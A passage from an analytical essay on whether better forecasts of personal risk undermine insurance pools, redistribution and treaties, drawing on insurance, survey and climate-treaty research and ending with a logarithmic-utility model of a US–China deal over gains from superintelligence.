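People who keep using the public service and buy private insurance only for extras avoid most of the double payment. Denmark has a widely praised public health system, yet nearly 2.2 million of its 5.8 million people have this kind of insurance through private-sector employers. Another Danish top-up plan requires proof of good health. Danes with such plans still pay taxes for the public system, but they may in time care less about how well it works.

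Private companies can also run a scheme while its funding stays shared. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of American public health insurance for older people, and according to Harvard's Ash Center, it overtook the traditional programme in 2023. The government pays the companies a lump sum to provide care, so taxpayers still share the cost.

Iversen and Rehm don't expect private insurers to take over all social insurance. A company can't credibly promise a healthy 25-year-old that later customers will pay for her care at 80. Poverty often lasts, so insuring people against it takes continuous payments from everyone else. In a recession, many unemployed people claim at once.

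### Insurance and credit

Companies rarely let researchers see the personal records they hold or their pricing algorithms. Iversen and Rehm say they therefore have to rely mostly on indirect evidence.

For life insurance, they used the growing number of reliable diagnostic tests, and life expectancy for each diagnosed disease, to approximate what insurers can find out. They expected the private market to grow as this information improved. Companies have tried to use it. *An introduction to "Big Data and the Welfare State"* (Iversen and Rehm, 2022) reports that the American insurer John Hancock announced in 2018 that it would stop selling traditional life insurance and sell only policies that track customers' health and activity through phones and wearable devices. *Personalizing solidarity*, a study of self-tracking in health insurance, cautions that data are of no use to a company until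 it has systems that can act on them.

The size of the market doesn't clearly bear out the prediction. *Addressing Obstacles to Life Insurance Demand* (Schanz) reports that life insurance premiums in OECD countries have fallen this century from 5.4 to 3.8 per cent of GDP. Low interest rates may explain part of the fall, because many life policies are also savings products. *Market Reaction to Transparency* (Dong, 2014) studied 31 European countries from 2003 to 2012 and found that demand for life insurance was generally higher where markets were more transparent, but that the relationship reversed in the crisis years from 2008.

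The most detailed evidence comes from American mortgages. *Information and Financialization* (Iversen and Rehm, 2022) analysed about 36 million loans that Freddie Mac, a government-backed company, bought or guaranteed between 1999 and 2019. Freddie Mac and its counterpart Fannie Mae had long absorbed most of the default risk, so banks had little reason to study borrowers closely. Around the start of 2008, the two companies began returning far more bad loans to the banks that had made them. Banks then took more care, and their average time to process a refinancing application rose from about 18 days in 2007 to almost 40 in 2009.

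Iversen and Rehm narrowed the data to about 15 million similar loans and measured how much interest rates varied among borrowers whose credit scores fell in the same ten-point band. This spread roughly doubled over the twenty years and jumped by about 40 per cent at the start of 2008. The jump was largest among borrowers with low scores, whose real risks vary most.

Iversen and Rehm accept that the financial crisis then under way might have widened the spread in other ways. The data also stop in 2019, so they reflect credit scores and older software rather than current AI. Still, they are good evidence that companies with a reason to learn more about people charge them more varied prices, though they don't cover whether voters then turn against a common pool.

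*A Quantitative Theory of Information and Unsecured Credit*, by Athreya, Tam and Young, reaches a similar conclusion about prices using a model of consumer loans. In the model, better information about what bankruptcy would cost each household explains a significant part of the wider spread in interest rates. Unlike the forecast in the insurance pool, this information also makes people slightly better off, judged in advance.

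Public insurance also affects how much a person suffers when lenders know that she is a bad risk. Before 2005, Germans who had been out of work for more than a year could draw about 57 per cent of their old wage indefinitely if they had few other assets. The Hartz IV reform replaced this with a low flat-rate benefit. In one survey, home ownership fell from 22.2 to 12.6 per cent among the unemployed and rose slightly among other households, a relative fall of 12.7 percentage points. In another survey, the relative fall was 7.5 points.

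Unemployed people who already owned homes were no more likely than others to give them up. Iversen and Rehm infer that banks had become less willing to lend to people who might be out of work for a long time, although they had no data on rejected applications. If they are right, cutting a public insurance pool can also cause its high-risk members to lose access to private credit.

### Jobs and opinions

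In Sweden, unions run the unemployment insurance funds, and each union recruits from a fairly narrow range of occupations. As more of the cost shifted from a common pool to the individual funds, differences between the funds grew sharply, until new legislation reduced them. In *Labor Market Risks*, Iversen and Rehm (2022) suggest that the same could happen to other public programmes. *Beyond Retrenchment*, a dissertation on the Swedish system, found that public unemployment insurance shrank while complementary benefits for the unemployed expanded.

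However, Swedes did not need big data to know that some occupations lose more jobs than others. A rule change split the insurance pool, and a later one partly reversed the split. The case is therefore better evidence of how segmentation affects people than of whether better information causes it.

In Germany, Iversen and Rehm found that a person's education, occupation and location increasingly predict her risks in the labour market, while private information matters less than it did. People's views on unemployment policy became more polarized over the same period. Iversen and Rehm think social networks play a part, because people who mostly talk to others in similar jobs judge their risk by that group rather than by the whole country.

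Opinions could have moved apart this way even if people had learned nothing new. By the formula above, if $\alpha$ is 0.3 and two people's real risks differ by 20 percentage points, their own estimates will typically differ by 6 points. This gap grows to 12 points if $\alpha$ doubles, but also if the difference between their real risks doubles to 40 points. Iversen and Rehm themselves say that the modern economy has strongly favoured educated professionals in growing cities, so some of the polarization may come from more unequal risks.

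### Why public pools have lasted

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 is an obvious counterexample to the theory. American insurers had more data about their customers than ever, yet Congress barred them from charging people more for being ill, extended public coverage for the poor and subsidized private plans for millions of others. Sage (2025), in *Money, Solidarity, and Half a Century of Health Reform*, counts the act as one of the two most sweeping attempts to remake American health care since 1965. The other failed in the early 1990s, when insurers knew much less about their customers.

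Iversen and Rehm reply that the act moved more people into publicly subsidized plans while the rest of the system kept fragmenting. Since the mid-1970s, large American companies have increasingly insured their own workforces, so statewide pools have broken up and healthy people subsidize sick ones much less. This description is fair, but if the theory says that data and democratic politics pull in opposite directions, a move in either direction can seem to confirm it. The theory is better at predicting conflict, since no Republican in Congress voted for the final act and the party spent years trying to repeal it.

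Party loyalty could explain that conflict even if data about risk played no part. The Becker Friedman Institute describes research on people who may avoid the act's insurance plans because they oppose government involvement. If healthy people leave a pool for this reason, the price rises for everyone else, just as it would if they left after reading a forecast.

The covid pandemic repeated the wartime test on a smaller scale. The American government expanded subsidies and public cover, and by 2023 the country had come closer to universal health insurance than ever. In 2025 Congress cut back public cover. The shared danger had passed by then, but power in Washington had also changed hands, so it's hard to say which mattered more.

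Compulsory health insurance has survived in many countries even though most people's costs in any one year are below average. One reason is that the 5 per cent of people with the highest costs are not always the same from year to year. If everyone had an independent 5 per cent chance each year of being in that group, about 95 per cent of people would be in it at least once in sixty years. The real figure is lower because illness often recurs in the same people. But most voters expect to grow old, and even an excellent forecast of their health next year leaves them unsure how much care they will need over the rest of their lives.

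Public insurance also redistributes income. Suppose cover costs an average of 100 per person and people pay in proportion to income. A man whose risk is 20 per cent below average costs the pool 80. If his income is 30 per cent below average, he pays only 70, so he would vote to keep the pool even after a perfect forecast of his risk. High earners pull up the average income in every rich country, so most people earn less than the average and many are in his position.

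Income also makes the evidence on public opinion harder to interpret. People with secure jobs and good health tend to be richer, and richer people tend to want less spending on social insurance. An engineer may oppose higher unemployment benefits because she has worked out that she is unlikely to need them, or because she objects to the tax. A researcher would have to change what she knows about her risk of unemployment, without changing her income or party, to find out which.

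## What people do when they are told where they stand

Researchers have run experiments that tell people where they stand, though mostly on income rather than the risk of unemployment. They ask people to guess how their income ranks, tell a randomly chosen half their actual rank, and then ask everyone the same political questions. Any difference between the two halves' answers should come from learning the rank. The argument's third premise is that people who learn their position will follow their interest. If so, people who learn they are richer than they thought should want less redistribution, and those who learn they are poorer should want more.

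Most people don't know exactly where they stand in the income distribution, and they tend to place themselves too near the middle. In one survey in Buenos Aires, only about 15 per cent of respondents put their household in the correct tenth.

### Learning that you are poorer than you thought

*Biased Perceptions of Income Distribution and Preferences for Redistribution* (Cruces, Pérez Truglia and Tetaz, 2012) reports the Buenos Aires survey. In 2009, interviewers asked people in 1,100 households how many of Argentina's 10 million households had a lower income than theirs, and told a random group the true number. They then asked everyone whether the government should help the poor with money, food or jobs. Argentina was debating cash payments to poor families at the time, so respondents near the bottom could expect to benefit.

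People who had overestimated their rank became more supportive after learning their true rank. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average support was 0.071 higher than that of similar people who weren't told, after adjusting for things like age and education. For comparison, the poorest and richest fifths of the sample differed by 0.11. But only about 330 people had overestimated their rank, and without the adjustment the difference was 0.029, which could easily be due to chance. The effect was larger and more robust among people whose guess was off by more than a tenth of the distribution.

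A much larger experiment points the other way. In *Why Are Relatively Poor People Not More Supportive of Redistribution?* (2021), Hoy and Mager surveyed over 30,000 people in ten countries and told half of them their position in the national income distribution. People who learned that they were poorer than they had thought became less concerned about inequality and no more supportive of redistribution. The American Economic Association reports that concern fell in seven of the ten countries. In Spain, 78.5 per cent of the control group thought the gap between rich and poor was too large, compared with 70.6 per cent of those who learned they were poorer than they had thought.

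This is surprising, because poor people who already know they are poor care more about inequality than those who don't. Hoy (2019), an earlier article with the same title, gives figures for five of the countries (India, Nigeria, Mexico, South Africa and Morocco). Poor people who placed themselves in the bottom two fifths were 15 to 28 percentage points more likely to prefer low inequality than those who placed themselves in the top two.

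Hoy and Mager think people use their own standard of living as a benchmark for what is acceptable. Suppose a family lives on 300 dollars a month, considers this an ordinary income, and thinks of anyone on less than 200 as poor. It then learns that it belongs to the poorest fifth. It realizes that fewer people live on less than 200 than it had supposed, and that "the poor" live much as it does, which it had considered tolerable. The family now sees more to gain from redistribution but less need for it, and the two effects may cancel out.

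Danish data are better than either of these, because Hvidberg, Kreiner and Stantcheva (2022), in *Social Positions and Fairness Views on Inequality*, could check people's answers against their tax records. They surveyed 9,415 Danes aged 45 to 50 and told half of them how they ranked among people born in the same year, and among those of the same sex, municipality, education and sector of work. People who learned that they ranked lower than they had thought rated inequality within their birth year as more unfair by 0.137, about 8 per cent of the difference in ratings between people at the bottom and people at the top.

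The findings conflict partly because people were asked different questions. The Argentines said whether they wanted particular forms of aid, while the Danes judged fairness and weren't asked about any policy. That doesn't explain why bad news made Danes more critical of inequality but made people in most of Hoy and Mager's countries less critical of it. Poor Danes may be too far from destitution to conclude that the poor live better than they had thought, but nobody has tested this.

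### Learning that you are richer than you thought

Good news matters more to the argument than bad news. In the flood town, the ninety households that learned they were safe were the ones that left.

In Argentina and Denmark, people who learned that they ranked higher than they thought did not significantly change their views. The Swedish results are different. Karadja, Möllerström and Seim (2017), in *Richer (and Holier) Than Thou?*, found that people who learned they were richer than they thought wanted less redistribution. The people who drove this result already leaned to the right, thought that taxes distort the economy, and believed that success comes from effort rather than luck. (The study couldn't say much about bad news, because 86 per cent of its respondents had underestimated their position.)

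Dutch households reacted similarly when van Rooij, Coibion and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping Up with the Jansens*, told them the average income or debt of households like theirs. Those who came to see themselves as relatively better off became more opposed to redistribution and spent more time socializing with their peers.

So good news sometimes has the effect the premise predicts, but it seems to work best on people who already had a principled reason to dislike redistribution. Alesina, Stantcheva and Teso found roughly the reverse in a 2018 study of five countries. Making people more pessimistic about a poor child's chances of getting ahead increased support for redistribution among left-wing respondents but not right-wing ones.

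Getting richer may have a stronger effect than reading about it. Hvidberg and colleagues compared Danes who had held the same income rank about ten years earlier. Those who had since been promoted to management rated inequality within their birth year 0.19 less unfair, and inequality within their own sector 0.42 less unfair. Those who had been unemployed rated inequality within their birth year 0.31 more unfair, more than twice the effect of bad news in the experiment. Promotion and unemployment aren't random, so some of this may reflect other differences between people. But a promotion also brings money and new colleagues, whereas a survey changes only what people believe about their rank. In *Rank vs Income*, Moene, Barth and Finseraas argue that income and rank have separate and sometimes opposing effects on politics. In their American and Norwegian data, the rich want less redistribution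 and social insurance than the poor, yet voters who become richer don't necessarily behave more like the rich.

None of these experiments produced a shift nearly as large as the flood town's, where a list of names changed ninety votes out of a hundred. The Spanish shift of about eight points would change about eight. It's also unclear how long such shifts last, since the Argentine, Danish and ten-country studies asked their political questions soon after giving people the news. *Mind the Income Gaps?* provides some evidence that they can last. It corrected people's beliefs about income gaps between groups and found that their views on redistribution were still different a year later, although these people had learned about society rather than about themselves.

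### Predicted losses from automation and AI

A person's present rank is only a rough guide to how a lasting policy will affect her. Suppose a tax takes 10 per cent of everyone's income and shares the proceeds equally, and the average income is 100. A woman who earns 80 pays 8 and receives 10, so she gains 2 a year. But if she expects to earn 130 for most of her career, she would lose 3 a year in that period, so she has a selfish reason to oppose the tax now. Economists have used this point to explain why many people with below-average incomes don't vote for more redistribution.

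People can learn about their future position from forecasts of automation. In three survey experiments reported in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang told American workers about the present and future effects of automation on jobs. The workers came to believe that automation threatened American jobs, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade did not change, nor did their support for policies to prepare workers for the disruption increase.

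Her respondents may have accepted that other people's jobs were at risk. In a 2016 survey by the Pew Research Center, about two-thirds of Americans expected that within fifty years robots and computers would do much of the work humans do now, yet 80 per cent of workers expected their own job to still exist. Marta Golin and Christopher Rauh gave American workers something closer to a distributional forecast, the probability of job loss in their own occupation. This information did change how much taxation and government support the workers wanted. Workers who believe such estimates can respond to them even though the estimates might be poor forecasts.

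Workers who fear automation may also want something other than compensation. Aina Gallego and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, surveyed workers in Spain, most of whom thought new technology had been good for their workplace. Those who worried about being replaced were hardly more likely than others to want compensation, but they were more likely to favour slowing the technology down. Researchers who asked only about redistribution would have missed this. The finding also matters for agreements to share the gains from AI, because people who expect to lose may prefer to prevent those gains.

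A more recent experiment found little response even to a much more dramatic forecast. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Anil Menon and Zhang had about 2,400 American adults read predictions that AI would transform the economy by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The date made little difference to their support for retraining or a universal basic income. But a date doesn't tell people whether they will gain or lose, so this is a weaker test of the third premise than Golin and Rauh's.

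### A rule that came to favour one party

Americans' views of the Electoral College changed far more than any of these experiments suggest. Nearly all states give all their electors to the candidate who wins the state, so a candidate can become president with fewer votes than an opponent. For decades the polling company Gallup has asked Americans whether they would amend the Constitution so that the candidate with the most votes nationwide wins.

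In 2011, 54 per cent of Republicans supported replacing the Electoral College with a national popular vote. In late 2016, just after Donald Trump won the presidency with almost 2.9 million fewer votes than Hillary Clinton, only 19 per cent did. Their support rose to 23 per cent in 2020 and 32 per cent in 2024. Pew, which words its question differently, found a larger rise, from 27 per cent in 2016 to 46 per cent in 2024.

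Electoral College reform had bipartisan support until Republicans learned that the existing system had just won them the presidency. This looks like a veil lifting, but the 2016 result gave them much less new information than their reaction implies. George W. Bush had also won in 2000 with fewer votes than Al Gore, and in 2011 a majority of Republicans were still willing to change the system. In 2012 the Electoral College would probably have helped Barack Obama in a tied national vote. A Republican who thought carefully about the next fifty years would have had little idea which party it would favour.

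The rival explanation is that voters followed their leaders. On election night in 2012, Trump called the Electoral College "a disaster for a democracy". After his own victory he called it "actually genius". In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz examined many cases in which an issue suddenly became prominent. He found that people often pick a politician first and then adopt the politician's position. Republican voters could have done the same without working out whom the Electoral College favoured.

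We can't tell from the polls which explanation is right, because the party's interest and its leaders' message changed together. But the agreement would be no safer if voters took their views from leaders who do calculate. A forecast would then need to reach only the leaders to undermine it, even though most people never read forecasts.

### How much self-interest explains

The weak effects in the experiments fit older research. The psychologists David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed it in *The Role of Self-Interest in Social and Political Attitudes* (1991) and concluded that people's material interests usually predict their political opinions poorly. Americans without health insurance, for example, were not much keener on national health insurance than insured Americans. Party, ideology and attitudes to social groups predicted opinions much better.

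Sears and Funk also found exceptions, mostly where the stakes were large and clear. Homeowners were more likely to support California's property tax revolt of the late 1970s, and smokers strongly oppose taxes and restrictions on smoking. Dennis Chong, Jack Citrin and Patricia Conley later found in *When Self-Interest Matters* (2001) that self-interest has more influence when people have a clear stake in a policy and something prompts them to think about it. If self-interest is weak because people can't easily see how a policy affects them, a cheap and accurate personal forecast, which most people in the older studies didn't have, would make it stronger.

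Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban think the general finding was overstated from the start. Researchers often measure the effect of self-interest among people with the same party and ideology. But if a man joined a party partly because its tax policy suited him, this method attributes his selfish vote to his party. Weeden and Kurzban also count interests that aren't financial, such as a religious minority's interest in rules against discrimination.

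People can change their minds quickly once a loss has happened. Yotam Margalit followed the same Americans through the recession that began in 2007 and found that losing a job made them much more supportive of welfare spending, especially if they were Republicans. Most of the change disappeared once they found work again, so their views followed their immediate interests.

### Forecasts that people would rather not believe

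People may also protect themselves from bad forecasts by avoiding or rejecting them. Each child of a parent with Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting it. A genetic test can show with near certainty whether they have inherited it, yet Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey report that fewer than one in ten people at risk take it before they have symptoms. Many of those who don't take it plan for work and children as if they were healthy.

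In a 2011 experiment, Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to estimate their chances of misfortunes such as cancer or burglary and then told them the average risk. People changed their estimates more when the average risk was lower than they had guessed. Punit Shah and others have argued that the statistical method could produce this pattern even if people were unbiased, so it's unclear how general the tendency is. The Argentine survey suggests that people can discount good news too. Cruces and colleagues suspect that richer respondents ignored the interviewer's correction because they were more confident in their own estimates, though their attitudes may not depend on exactly how high they rank.

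Even if people reject bad news, this does little to protect a risk pool. A high-risk member who ignores her forecast still thinks her risk is average and stays in the pool, but she would also have stayed if she had believed it. A low-risk member may leave even if she only partly believes hers. Scepticism would protect the pool if it came from low-risk members, but they have the least reason to doubt their forecasts because the news is good.

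Disbelief does more damage to agreements that depend on the losers to ask for them. If workers in a doomed occupation don't believe the forecast, they won't seek retraining or compensation while they still have the bargaining power to get it.

### Voting, leaving and lobbying

People have much less to gain from a selfish vote against a public insurance pool than from leaving it. Suppose that abolishing the pool would save a woman 1,000 dollars, and that her vote has a one-in-100,000 chance of deciding the matter. Voting selfishly is then worth one cent to her on average. If she likes to think of herself as a good neighbour, that will easily outweigh the cent. But if the law lets her leave the pool on her own, staying in to be a good neighbour costs her the full 1,000 dollars. *Democracy and Decision* (1993), by Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky, makes this point about voting. Brennan also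 wrote about the veil of uncertainty with Buchanan.

People do leave an insurance pool when leaving saves them money. In the mid-1990s Harvard University cut its subsidies for employees' more generous health plans, and employees had to pay much more for the most generous one. David Cutler and Sarah Reber found that the employees who left that plan were younger and healthier than those who stayed. The plan's costs per member rose, so its price rose too, and within three years Harvard had to drop it. Many of those who left may well have favoured national health insurance.

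Survey experiments measure only opinions, and giving an opinion commits a person to even less than voting does, so they are weak evidence of whether people will stay in a pool that they can leave. The third premise is close to true for voluntary insurance but much weaker for a compulsory scheme that voters could repeal. Forecasts might sway a few per cent of voters, and more if a party takes up the cause, which is enough to decide only a close vote.

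Organised groups behave more as the premise predicts, for reasons the economist Mancur Olson gave in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule costs a million households 5 dollars each and earns fifty companies 100,000 dollars each. The totals are equal, but few households will spend an afternoon fighting over 5 dollars, while each company can afford a lobbyist. Companies also employ staff to work out how a rule will affect them, and have shareholders who may object if they give up money on principle.

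Unions have reacted to AI and automation much more strongly than the workers in Zhang's experiments did. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for almost five months in 2023 and won a contract that limits how studios can use AI to write scripts. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts struck in October 2024 and secured limits on automation in their ports. Both groups expected to lose from a technology and acted before most of the losses had arrived. Both also reached a deal, so a group can pursue its own interest without ending agreement.

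A government negotiating a treaty is more like the dockworkers' union than like someone answering a survey, because it employs people to calculate what it stands to gain and can refuse to sign.

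## Agreements between states, on climate and on the gains from advanced AI

No one can force a government to join a treaty or stay in one, whereas a town can fine a household that stops paying into its flood pool and a parliament can make everyone join a health scheme. If a forecast shows that a state would be better off outside a treaty, the other members have to offer it better terms or let it leave. Treaties are therefore a hard test of the argument's fourth premise, that bargaining will not restore agreement on comparable terms. So far the test has been mostly theoretical. Economists have worked out how better information would affect climate treaties, and a 2026 essay makes a similar analysis of a deal between the United States and China over the gains from advanced AI.

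### How a treaty holds together without force

When a country cuts its emissions, it pays the whole cost but every country shares the benefit. Finus and Pintassilgo (2010), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, describe this with a simple payoff. If country $i$ cuts its emissions by $q_i$ and all countries together cut theirs by $Q$, and cutting is equally costly everywhere, the country gets

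$$b_i Q - \frac{q_i^2}{2}$$

Here $b_i$ is the country's benefit from each unit that any country cuts. The second term is the country's cost of making its own cuts, which rises faster the more it cuts.

A country outside the treaty considers only its own payoff and cuts emissions by $b_i$. The members maximize their joint payoff, so each cuts by the sum of all the members' benefits. The treaty is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. Countries are tempted to leave because they would still benefit from whatever the others cut.

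In an example with three countries, each gets a benefit of 2 for every unit that any of them cuts. With no treaty, each cuts 2 and gets 2 × 6 − 2 = 10. If all three sign, each cuts 6 and gets 2 × 18 − 18 = 18. If one stays out, it cuts 2 while the others cut 4 each, and it still gets 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, so it gains nothing by leaving. The treaty holds only because the economists assume that an indifferent country signs.

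Countries first decide whether to join a climate agreement, then how much to cut emissions. They may discover their own benefits before they join (full learning), after they join but before they cut (partial learning), or too late for either decision (no learning).

### Three countries find out what they stand to gain

The best-known result comes from Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*. In their model, three countries will benefit differently from cutting emissions, but each has the same chance of ending up with any of the three benefits. All three sign an agreement if they negotiate before learning their own benefits, but at most two sign if they negotiate afterwards, and none does if the benefits differ enough. Na and Shin concluded that better scientific information might well leave the countries worse off, because countries are more alike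 before the uncertainty is resolved.

We can see why by giving the three countries benefits of 1, 2 and 3, so that the average is still 2.

| Benefit per unit | Payoff if all three sign | Payoff if it alone stays out | Payoff with no treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| 3 | 36 | 22.5 | 13.5 |

The country with a benefit of 1 leaves because the treaty requires it to make the same cut as the others, though it benefits only a third as much as the top country. If the other two kept the treaty, the middle country would get 9.5, less than the 10 it gets with no treaty, so it leaves too. The three countries' total payoff falls from 54 to 29.

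Unlike the members of the insurance pool, the governments in the model don't mind risk, so the treaty has no insurance value that a forecast could destroy. Ignorance helped them only because it led them all to expect the same average benefit, and equal cuts suit countries that expect equal benefits.

Timing also matters more than it did in the pool. If the countries sign first and learn their benefits before they cut, the treaty is more stable than it is in complete ignorance. A country deciding whether to sign expects a payoff of 18 inside the treaty and 17 outside (the average of 10.5, 18 and 22.5). But this assumes that signing is final. The country that draws a benefit of 1 gets a payoff of 0, when it could have had 10.5 by staying out, and a real government in that position might well try to withdraw.

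The United States helped negotiate the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set emission ceilings for 38 countries, and abandoned it in 2001. In a letter to senators, President George W. Bush said he opposed the treaty partly because of "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge". He may have had other reasons, but uncertainty at least gave him a respectable excuse to leave, whereas in Na and Shin's model it makes countries more likely to cooperate.

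### Many countries, few signatures

Finus and Pintassilgo's model allows any number of countries. Three countries sign when they don't know their own benefits, whether there are three in total or a hundred. If they do know and there are at least four, only the two with the most to gain sign.

With ten countries whose benefits run from 1 to 10, their formulas give these results:

| Situation | Countries that sign | Expected total payoff |
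|---|---|---|
| No treaty, benefits unknown | 0 | 2,874 |
| Full learning | 2 | 3,607 |
| Partial learning | 3 | 4,268 |
| No learning | 3 | 4,326 |
| Everyone cooperates | 10 | 15,125 |

Full learning costs the ten countries about a sixth of what they would have had in ignorance. That is a real loss, but it looks small beside the one they suffer because seven of them stay out in any case. A government that wanted to save the climate in this world would do better to worry about free-riding than about forecasts. (Partial learning does slightly worse than no learning because countries that know their benefits cut by unequal amounts. Since each extra unit costs more than the last, unequal cuts are an expensive way to reach a given total.)

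In *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, Fujita also extended the three-country model and found no significant difference between negotiating before and after learning. So even the direction of Na and Shin's result depends on details of the model.

The effect of a forecast depends especially on what the countries learn from it. Na and Shin's countries know the total benefit but not how it will be divided. *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2009) includes a case in which countries are unsure how much they will all benefit, so a forecast gives them all the same information. Three countries sign with or without the forecast, but they do better with it because they can choose the right cuts. A model's forecast of how fast the ice sheets will melt would be closer to this case, while a forecast of what the melting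 will cost each country would be closer to Na and Shin's.

The economists Charles Kolstad and Alistair Ulph reached a gloomier result even for news that affects everyone alike. In their model a country either cuts fully or doesn't cut at all, so a treaty attracts only as many members as it needs to make cutting worthwhile. Suppose there are 20 countries, cutting costs a country 1, and each cut gives every country a benefit of either 0.11 or 0.51, with equal chances. If they learn the benefit is 0.11, ten must sign to make cutting worthwhile, and ten do. If they learn it is 0.51, two are enough and the other eighteen stay out. The total payoff to all 20 countries, averaged over the two cases, is 15.2. If they knew only the average benefit of 0.31, four would sign and the total payoff would average 20.8. So a forecast can shrink a treaty by showing that a few countries could profitably act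 without the rest.

### Paying reluctant countries to stay

So far, no country could pay another to sign. Finus and Pintassilgo then add transfers that give each member what it would get by leaving, plus a share of whatever is left over. This works whenever the members get more in total under the treaty than the sum of what each would get by leaving alone.

In the example with benefits of 1, 2 and 3, the treaty yields a total of 54. The three countries would get 10.5, 18 and 22.5 by leaving, a total of 51, so there are 3 units left to share. The country with the highest benefit can give up 12.5 of its 36, giving 11.5 to the country with the lowest benefit and 1 to the middle one. The countries then get 11.5, 19 and 23.5, each 1 more than by leaving, which restores the treaty that the forecast destroyed and its total of 54.

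The treaty is also sturdier than before. With three identical countries it left no surplus, because each was indifferent between staying and leaving. Differences help because a country with a lot to gain can pay for cuts in countries that can cut at the same cost but have little reason to. If the countries differ enough, the treaty can also grow. A country with a benefit of 9 can hold together a treaty of four with countries whose benefits are 1, 2 and 3, whereas four identical countries never could.

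The table compares full learning with no learning, in terms of the countries' expected total payoff, across the two papers by Finus and Pintassilgo.

| What countries learn | Without transfers | With transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Worse | No different with three countries, worse with four to nine, better with ten or more |
| Whose cuts are costly | Worse with up to seven countries, better with eight or more | Better |
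| How much everyone benefits | Better | Better |
| How much and who | Worse with fewer than 29 countries, better with 29 or more | Better |

In *The role of uncertainty and learning* (2013), the published version of the 2009 paper, Finus and Pintassilgo call the conditions in which learning does harm "rather the exception than the rule". That seems right for their model. The fourth premise mostly fails for climate treaties, provided the winners can pay the losers.

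This is a large proviso, because Finus and Pintassilgo assume that payments cost nothing to make, that members have committed themselves to pay, and that they all believe the same science. They suggest that members could pay in emission permits, giving extra permits to the countries they need to attract. In the model, though, the country with the most to gain from cuts pays the country that climate change would hurt least, and the payer may be a poor, low-lying country that can't afford it. An accurate and impartial forecast can break a treaty, but negotiators also need one to repair it, because governments would then find it harder to exaggerate their losses in order to be paid more.

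In laboratory versions of the treaty game, coalitions are often larger than the theory predicts, partly because players who dislike unequal outcomes are slower to leave. Governments may not share that dislike. These experiments also provide more evidence about free-riding than about how players react when they learn how much they would benefit.

### Before anyone knows who will win

States negotiating a climate treaty have to share a cost, but those negotiating over advanced AI might have to share nearly all future power and resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, in their paper for Forethought on the intelligence explosion, that the United States and China could agree now that whichever of them reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of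 all of it. They would need to agree before either has superintelligence, because the one that gets it would no longer have a reason to share.

They make the same argument about power within a country. Nearly all Americans might agree today that no individual or tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer which people AI could make powerful, those people will work harder to keep and extend their power, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it will then be too late to impose limits on them. Unlike the low-risk residents who block the agreement in the flood town, these people don't need to be a majority, because they may be strong enough to ignore one.

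Moorhouse's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (Forethought, 2026) turns the first of these arguments into a model. In the model, one of two powers will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each side's utility is the base-10 logarithm of what it controls, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

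If the United States wins with probability $p$, its expected utility from racing is

$$p \log_{10} 10{,}000 + (1-p)\log_{10} 1 = 4p$$

A guaranteed $10^{4p}$ units would give it the same utility, so it will accept any deal that offers more. China will accept anything above $10^{4(1-p)}$. A deal gives them 10,000 units to divide between them, so once each has its minimum, the surplus is

$$S(p) = 10{,}000 - 10^{4p} - 10^{4(1-p)}$$

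At even odds, the race is worth only 100 units to each side, so a deal that gives each side that much leaves 9,800 to divide. An even split of the total gives each side 5,000, fifty times as much. The gap is this large because logarithmic utility gives defeat so much weight. A side that falls from 100 units to 1 loses as much utility as it would gain by rising from 100 to 10,000.

### A forecast changes the terms first

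Now let a forecast move the odds. The surplus falls slowly at first, then fast.

| Leader's chance of winning | Surplus | Smallest share the leader will accept | Weaker side's share if they split the surplus equally | Weaker side's share under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 8,409 | 16% | 42% | 22% |
| 90% | 6,016 | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| 95% | 3,689 | 63% | 18% | 6% |
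| 99% | 879 | 91% | 4% | 2% |

The last column uses a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which picks the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains in utility. Under this rule, each side's share is close to its chance of winning.

The leader prefers an even split to racing until its chance of winning, $p$, exceeds about 92 per cent. An even split gives it a utility of $\log_{10} 5{,}000$, or about 3.7, while racing gives it an expected utility of $4p$. But a leader with an 80 per cent chance has no reason to settle for half merely because half is better than no agreement, since it can ask for more and expect to get it.

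So a fairly confident forecast does its damage long before it rules out a deal. When the odds move from 50 to 80 per cent, six-sevenths of the surplus survives, and a reader who looked only at whether the two powers could still agree would conclude that little had changed. Meanwhile the weaker side's share may have fallen from a half to less than a quarter. Unlike the flood town, the two powers can keep bargaining almost to the end, but like Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists they no longer agree on comparable terms. (They could not bargain quite to the end. The loser of a race keeps 1 unit that the deal doesn't include, so above about 99.999 per cent even the deal disappears.)

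Those terms are still far better for the weaker side than racing. At 90 per cent, racing is worth 2.5 units to it, while the harsher of the two rules gives it more than 1,100. If it cares more about survival and a decent future than about parity, that may be enough for it to accept.

### Why both sides lose by waiting

Neither side can expect the odds to move in its favour. If both knew that next year's forecast would probably be better for the United States, they would already have raised their estimate of its chances this year. Today's probability is therefore the average of the probabilities they might hold next year.

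The surplus doesn't average out in the same way, because its graph bends downwards everywhere. In calculus terms,

$$S''(p) = -16(\ln 10)^2\left(10^{4p} + 10^{4(1-p)}\right) < 0$$

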